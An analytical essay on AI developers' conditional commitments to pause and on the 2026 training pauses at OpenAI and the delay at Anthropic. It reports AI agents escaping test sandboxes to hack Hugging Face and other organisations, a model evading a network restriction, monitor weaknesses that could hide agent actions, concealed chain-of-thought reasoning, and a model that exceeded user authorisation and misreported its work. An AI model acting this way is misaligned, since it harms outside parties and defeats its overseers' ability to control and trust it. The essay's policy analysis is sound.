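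The policy was also unfinished. Anthropic had not yet written the safeguards for ASL-4 and promised to do so before it reached ASL-3. It had made a related commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below, but dropped it in March 2025 because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In May 2025 it put its ASL-3 safeguards into use and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the relevant danger came from many users evading the safeguards, not from the few employees able to steal a model.

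### Stopping training or withholding release

The main policies differ in whether a company must stop developing a dangerous model or only withhold it from release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023 as a "living document", rated risks from low to critical after accounting for safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its risks were medium or lower, and continue developing it only if they were high or lower. The 2025 version kept two tiers: models with "High" capability need adequate safeguards before release, and those with "Critical" capability also need them during development. OpenAI had not worked out the safeguards for the Critical tier, so the framework required it to halt further development until it had. OpenAI first had to apply the Critical tier in 2026, to GPT-6 Astra.

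Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Under the framework, if a model set off a warning before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause release or further development, or take other measures such as more precise tests. It could therefore keep training the model while it ran those tests.

Days later, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. The signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below a threshold.

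| Promise | When the company must withhold release | When it must stop development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Safeguards for the model's level are missing | Same condition |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Risk is above medium after safeguards | Risk is above high after safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Safeguards for a dangerous ability are missing | Perhaps under the same condition, since a hold is one of several options |
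| Seoul, 2024 | Safeguards can't keep risk below the company's threshold | Same condition |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A High model lacks adequate safeguards | A Critical model lacks adequate safeguards |

By mid-2024, most of the leading Western developers had promised in writing to stop development under some condition. But each signatory at Seoul set its own thresholds and judged its own safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject its safety advisers' recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from 2025, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it specifies little about the level of assurance OpenAI must reach.

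### If a rival doesn't stop

In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself an exception, writing in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

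The third condition may be easier to meet than it sounds. Once a rival has released a model that helps people break into computers, a second such model may add little harm, even if the two together do a lot. Every company after the first could then relax its rules without breaking its promise.

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until safeguards kept the risks acceptably low. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

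Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. This uncertainty left Anthropic with a weak case for asking others to act. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, some safeguards for the highest levels were probably beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". It could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

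The current version (3.4) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem" in which, if a responsible developer paused while others went ahead, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but wants to prepare for it.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk,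 and it will delay until it has contained it as well as they have.

The first promise resembles the behavior of the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which is only as careful as its lead allows. The second resembles Fermi and Rabi's conditional pledge on the hydrogen bomb. Neither covers a close race with a careless rival, where a developer would lose the most by keeping a promise to stop. In that case Anthropic would have to publish its reasons for continuing, describe the competition and explain what it had done to warn the public and seek regulation. Its board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, would have to approve the report. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover.

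### Was the old promise unconditional?

Critics usually complain that Anthropic promised to stop regardless of its rivals, then withdrew the promise before keeping it could require any sacrifice. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund confirm that the old policy contained a commitment to pause. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic argued that if Anthropic had always meant its commitment to depend on other companies, it could have written that down. The critic called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "of course massive".

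A footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic would then be adding little risk. But Anthropic would have had to invoke that exception, and it now describes its earlier commitment as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The critics are therefore right that the change was large.

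Whether it was wrong is harder to decide. It is better for a company to admit early that it would break its promise under pressure, because governments may otherwise rely on restraint that never comes. But the argument about rivals is weaker for dangers that arise separately at each company, such as sabotage by its own AI systems. The policy covers this danger, and pausing would reduce it at Anthropic whatever its rivals did.

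Anthropic can answer that if it paused, it would still lose influence and the chance to study advanced models. That may be true, but every developer can make the same claim about itself, and nobody can easily check it.

### A threshold reached in November 2026

Anthropic met its threshold for automated AI research within nine months of the rewrite. Anthropic says a developer crosses this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold a year, it would instead grow 81-fold.

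Anthropic revised this definition twice in 2026. In July it ruled out a case where AI tools made research dramatically faster but overall progress stayed constant or slowed. It explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize". This revision made the threshold harder to meet, but on 10 November Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met it, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). According to a technical report published the day before, Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though this assessment was uncertain.

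METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. It also found that Anthropic was developing its systems faster, at about twice the pace of a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

This was foresight in the strict sense, because Anthropic based its decision on models it did not yet have. The 2025 policy would have barred it from training a model past a comparable threshold without stronger safeguards. The current policy requires an outside review if Anthropic leaves important information out of the published risk report for such a model, and requires a delay only in the two situations described above. Anthropic did postpone its next training run that month, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* describes the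 delay as voluntary.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

Conditional commitments have had some effect. Anthropic credits its policy with making staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, and in May 2025 its filters against chemical and biological misuse were ready when it needed them. Because the company had decided in advance to require the filters, nobody had to argue for them when a finished model was ready to sell. This is Anthropic's own account, and it describes the safeguards as having "reasonable costs". The commitment has not yet required a safeguard that would have delayed training for a year.

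According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union began requiring developers to publish such plans. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach alongside these legal duties. These laws make it harder for a company to abandon its plan quietly, but the company still chooses what the plan requires.

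Anthropic's new public goals, which it grades itself on, have a similar limit. One goal was to build a system that could find ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it achieved this in October, almost three months early. The goal was useful and fairly demanding, but Anthropic had chosen it partly because it expected to succeed.

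Precise wording also helps critics. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included the loss of "unilateral commitments to slow or stop" in a list of complaints against Anthropic in October 2026. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with examples of choices that had cost it money, including delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi Mowshowitz, who recounts the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these choices were costly but thinks circumstances forced several of them. Even taken at face value, they show only that Anthropic sometimes holds back, while a rival deciding whether it can safely stop needs to know in advance when Anthropic will do so.

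Employees might be the best enforcers, since they can see what outsiders can't. Anthropic shares its full risk reports with at least 200 of them, accepts anonymous complaints and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns. But many employees now have a lot of money to lose. After the company's stock market debut in November, its 5,300 employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, according to figures in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

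The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the board's seven directors. This gives people outside management some power to resist changes to the policy made for convenience. However, the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model for extra tests, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control.

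*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) contains the year's simplest promise to stop, made outside the policy. Amodei rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He believed AI could be built safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike the policy, this promise doesn't depend on what rivals do. But it has no test, threshold or date, and only Anthropic's leaders can know whether their belief has changed.

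## OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's written promise did include a threshold, and in August 2026 the company concluded that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached it. OpenAI was already slowing down because its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. Between July and October, OpenAI paused training twice, postponed its largest planned training run and cancelled the release of one model, but it also released Astra during that period.

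### What stopped and for how long

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers use RL to train agents, models that carry out long tasks by running programs, browsing the web or using other tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI counted its frontier RL runs among its riskiest work because they can give a very capable model access to sensitive systems and networks.

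| What stopped | When | What continued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research use of the most capable models with code execution or internet-connected tools | From 20 July, then restored case by case | Work that needed neither |
| Astra work that fell short of new security rules | From 7 August, with much of it still on hold on 18 August | Astra training and tests that met the rules |
| RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, apparently over by 18 August | Some other research |
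| The largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Security tests using AI agents |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved on 28 September | Work on the underlying model |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* dates the first stop to 20 July, when OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. OpenAI announced the two-week RL pause on 18 August but did not give its start or end date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the largest run was one of several meant for future versions of Astra. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

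The second pause followed an escape on 20 September, when an internal research model that was supposed to train without internet access got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI reported the escape on 25 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, which is probably a mistake, since an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October would have started on 20 September.

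The pauses had little effect on customers. tbreak noted that the August pause covered training and left models already in use running. On 29 September, during the second pause, OpenAI announced a new line of agents called Dots.

### An attack and a forecast

The July attack began during a cybersecurity test. A group of OpenAI's agents escaped from the environment meant to contain them and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were looking for answers to the test, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*. Any restraint that resulted was a reaction to harm that had already happened.

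OpenAI restricted its work on Astra because of what the model might do, since Astra had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said that after its latest tests it could not rule out that Astra was at the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused Astra work that didn't meet its stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this could be the first time a leading AI company had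 committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

On 18 August OpenAI gave both developments and rapid progress in its internal research as reasons for slowing down, without ranking them. The attack was probably the main cause of the two-week pause. OpenAI began shutting down research systems 17 days before it reached its conclusion about Astra. Earlier in the week of that conclusion, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described the two-week pause as following the Hugging Face incident, and it linked the two again in another September post.

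Foresight explains more of the limits on Astra itself, which OpenAI's framework called for whether or not anyone had been attacked. OpenAI put its largest training run on hold partly because it wanted a more secure place to train, a lesson from July, and partly because it wanted more evidence about how its next models would behave before it made them more capable.

Without the attack, OpenAI might well have tightened security around Astra and left the rest of its training alone. Before July, the company did not monitor all the training and inference (running a model to get its output) that involved tools. It could have recognised this gap in advance, but closed it only after its agents had broken into someone else's computers.

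### What the pauses cost and bought

OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't give a sum. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computation being monitored, though the overhead varies a lot from job to job. If a job needs 1,000 chips to run a model, monitoring it would take about 200 more. The estimate applies only to monitored inference, not to all of OpenAI's computation, but this overhead is ongoing, unlike the pauses, which were temporary.

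The effect on OpenAI's competitive position is harder to estimate. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September report in which Mozilla put the leading closed American models just over four months ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If OpenAI had made no progress for two weeks, it would have lost about a ninth of such a lead. The real loss was probably smaller, because much of its work continued.

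In return, OpenAI got stronger isolation around its research. It redesigned its networks so that one compromised service should not by itself give an agent access to the internet or to other internal systems. It also built detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work.

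Some of this depends on reading a model's chain of thought. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research, including some by Anthropic, has found that the chain of thought does not always reflect a model's real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew about the problem and had designed its training to make models less likely to conceal their aims in this way. Two weeks later, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

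The September escape partly tested the new safeguards. The monitors alerted staff after 15 minutes, well within the target. But the isolation had failed, and staff did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. If the alert was serious enough for the 30-minute rule to apply, they were about two hours late.

During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environment to look for other ways out. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had exploited and barred internet access for frontier training. It said it had found no route that an agent could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. But the August repairs had left several openings, and OpenAI had restarted its largest run on 28 August believing that its new security requirements were in place.

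On 22 October, METR and another outside evaluator, Redwood Research, reported more problems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which suggests that Hugging Face was only the most serious case.

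Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many people in the industry believe in the dangers they describe, but that leading companies also have commercial reasons to want rules that restrict cheaper competitors. A pause is better evidence of sincerity than a warning, because the company has to give something up. It is still weak evidence that OpenAI would sacrifice much for strangers, because a company whose agents have escaped their controls inside its own research systems needs to secure those systems anyway, to protect its work and avoid lawsuits.

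### From Critical to released in two days

On 1 September OpenAI said it now believed Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems, and warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

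Supporters of OpenAI can say that the safeguards worked as designed. The framework allowed the company to release a Critical model with adequate safeguards, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened them. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it failed about a fifth as often. OpenAI also tested both models, with their usual safeguards off, in a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, where they could attack surrounding systems instead of solving their task. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

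A critic can answer that the threshold didn't stop anything. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after first warning about it, and OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were good enough. It had to define what a Critical model required while it was preparing to sell one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, because the tests were different, but OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date" depends on which test one chooses.

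The threshold also gave no warning of the harm that occurred. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on models below the threshold.

The framework seems to have changed when and how OpenAI released Astra, but not whether it did. This was probably the effect OpenAI intended. OpenAI judged the safeguards ready after a fairly short delay, so nobody yet knows what it would do if a valuable model needed a safeguard that took a year to build. Early reactions reflected this uncertainty. Gina Neff, who directs a technology policy centre at Cambridge, described the August announcement as "safety by press release" in comments reported by tbreak, and questioned whether a company's own precautions are enough without government supervision. The analyst Zvi Mowshowitz was pleased by the announcement but said that the details and follow-through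 mattered.

OpenAI did withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed a different kind of test. The model was better than its predecessor at difficult tasks, but it sometimes exceeded what a user had authorised without asking. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model behaved more deceptively and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI said the model was not involved in the September escape.

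The decision was a case of foresight, because OpenAI acted on internal tests before any customer could use the model. OpenAI also lost fairly little by it, since GPT-6 Astra remained on sale and an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. The company was under outside pressure too. It announced the decision eight days after the September escape and, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI gave up the launch but continued scaling. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it planned to find out what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model for possible use in later versions.

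### What Meta did meanwhile

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a slowdown in an essay at the start of August, before OpenAI announced its own. He argued that any policy that delayed American models by even a month could seriously damage the country's lead. Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg* reports that at about the same time, a Meta model called Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company during an outside firm's test, so Meta had recent evidence of the same danger. The trade publication PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* that month to contrast the two companies.

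On 15 September, Zuckerberg wrote that every lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models at a safe pace, as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, and had not asked anyone else to do the same. His reasons, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, were that users won't want agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. He also said Meta was committed to using most of its computing power to serve people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

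His argument leaves out harm to outsiders that neither customers nor courts would make the company pay for. His example also weakens his warning about delays, since Meta held Muse back for several months and still did very well with it. He could reply that one company's choice differs from a policy that holds back every American developer at once. But OpenAI's two-week pause was much shorter than Meta's delay, so it was unlikely to ruin OpenAI.

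Meta was catching up while OpenAI paused. Meta's Muse assistant came out in September and topped Apple's app charts. In October Meta released two more models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and Zuckerberg said they had reached the frontier. By Meta's own figures, they beat the best OpenAI and Anthropic models in areas such as coding. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Vals, an independent testing company, ranked Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI had released Astra less than six weeks earlier with its cyber functions restricted, which may have affected the ranking. The ranking also did not measure Meta's safeguards. Meta planned to spend $145 billion on computing in 2026, about twice what it spent in 2025.

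Forlini argues that a slowdown is only as effective as its weakest link, so Meta's refusal could make the whole effort pointless. This is a good argument about criminals, who can switch to whichever capable model has the fewest restrictions. But OpenAI could reduce the danger of escaping agents by stopping its own runs, whatever Meta did, so the argument is poor for that danger.

When OpenAI's leaders proposed common safety standards in November, they said the pause in training and evaluation had put the company at a competitive disadvantage. They complained that OpenAI had to make such choices alone, without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The complaint is reasonable, because even a developer that would gladly stop if its rivals did needs some way to see what they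 are doing. Zuckerberg had at least said plainly that Meta would not join a coordinated slowdown, but his account of Muse's delay gave outsiders no way to check how careful Meta had been. Rivals had a similar problem with OpenAI, which restarted training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. A competitor that had paused in response could have waited three weeks without knowing that OpenAI had resumed.

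## Anthropic's delay of its next model, November 2026

Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay and several smaller measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic says that no incident prompted the delay, whereas OpenAI's pauses began after its own agents had attacked another company. If Anthropic's account is correct, the delay is the closest an AI company has come to limiting scaling through foresight alone.

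### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic's main measure was to delay pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require better security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) before it trained its next generation of models. It therefore moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces the passage.

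Anthropic has practical reasons to do this work before pretraining. A thief can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist, so protection added midway through the run may come too late. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic is also reviewing its training data to improve alignment. The data is easier to change before a model has learned from it.

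Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. This does little to slow the company's internal research, because staff can still use the models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that unreleased models drove the company's recent acceleration. Anthropic did delay the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

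As a third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt and can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as experimental. Amodei argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. He thinks the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and says Anthropic may lengthen its own over time.

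A hypothetical example suggests that a 14-day wait delays research only slightly. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 10% faster than the old one. In 14 days with the old model, they would do work that takes 12.7 days with the new one, so the wait would set them back by 1.3 days. A 90-day wait would set them back by about eight days. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and at that pace a new model would often be ready before a 90-day wait for the previous one had ended.

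Anthropic moved dozens of people from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams to security, alignment and monitoring. It was moving well over 100 people, though reports differ slightly on whether that number includes those dozens. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, but that count gives little indication of how serious the problems were. It also replaced some outside software with its own and built restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights.

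Smaller-scale research continued. The delay applied to the pretraining of one model, so Anthropic could presumably also keep improving models it had already pretrained.

### Was it foresight?

Amodei wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents", or to a credible concern that one had occurred. Even if this is true, earlier incidents could have made the company more cautious.

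On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It had also blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Much of this was a reaction to harm that had already happened.

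However, some of the effort began in April, more than three months before the disclosure, when Anthropic started moving about 150 product engineers to security work. The November delay also had a different purpose from the summer repairs. In July the problem was that a model had got out of its tests and into other people's systems, which better protection against theft of the weights would not have prevented. The delay was mainly meant to prevent theft of the next model, which did not yet exist, and to make that model behave better.

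The delay therefore looks like a decision based on a forecast, and the summer's incidents had probably made the decision-makers more willing to believe that forecast. It is less clear that Anthropic was acting to protect people outside the company, since a stolen or badly behaved model would hurt Anthropic too.

Anthropic also had reason to think it was running out of time to prepare. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the company had invited METR to study its pace earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR's findings came out 25 days before Amodei's essay.

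### How METR measured the acceleration

METR worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

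The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. If the scores had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, a 1.9-fold speed-up would mean 19 points a year.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
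| The same comparison with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may reflect an index that understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do.

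METR also said its figure could be too high, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. But the figure could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and AI was taking over more research tasks. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reproduces METR's summary of these reasons in German.

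Staff gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls, where employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

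METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and other causes added 0.2. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* notes that models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important stages of training. They mostly sped up human researchers.

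METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. This limits what delaying pretraining can achieve. Researchers can keep using AI to find better training methods for six weeks, then start a more efficient run in January. The 14-day wait targets the cause more directly but is much shorter.

Anthropic had the right to remove unpublished information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR wrote that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements.

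McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but told critics that publishing the causes would give rivals a "roadmap", according to ETV Bharat. He has a point, since the race model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that information about who is ahead can make a race more dangerous. But rivals have less reason to believe the warning if outsiders can't see the evidence.

Anthropic may have known more than it published. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the company's public report in August stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In a private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and called a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. Outside experts had expected much less. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast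 a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz).

### What six weeks costs

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a few months means three, six weeks is almost half of the lead over an American rival. It is 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models.

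According to profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, Amodei said in a footnote that continuing smaller-scale work would recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had also lost time. Its two training pauses that summer and autumn lasted about 25 days in total, although they stopped different kinds of work.

The six-week delay is a large sacrifice for Anthropic in a close race, but it slows the technology only slightly. If the company were moving at twice its former pace and made no progress for six weeks of a year, it would still make about 1.8 years' worth of progress at the old pace. The delay's value for safety depends on what Anthropic does with the time.

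### Google's releases and Anthropic's share price

Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article critical of Amodei's plan. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

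These releases all came before Amodei's essay, so they don't show how Google responded to the delay. But Google released models in October even though, according to the Indian Express, Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's call in September for the whole industry to slow down. Google had also disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked into three companies during a test in May. Google may have slowed some training without saying so, since the models released in October could have finished training earlier, but customers and rivals saw no sign of it.

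Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45 on the day of the essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had sold $81 billion of shares at $83 each in its stock market debut on 19 November, the largest on record.

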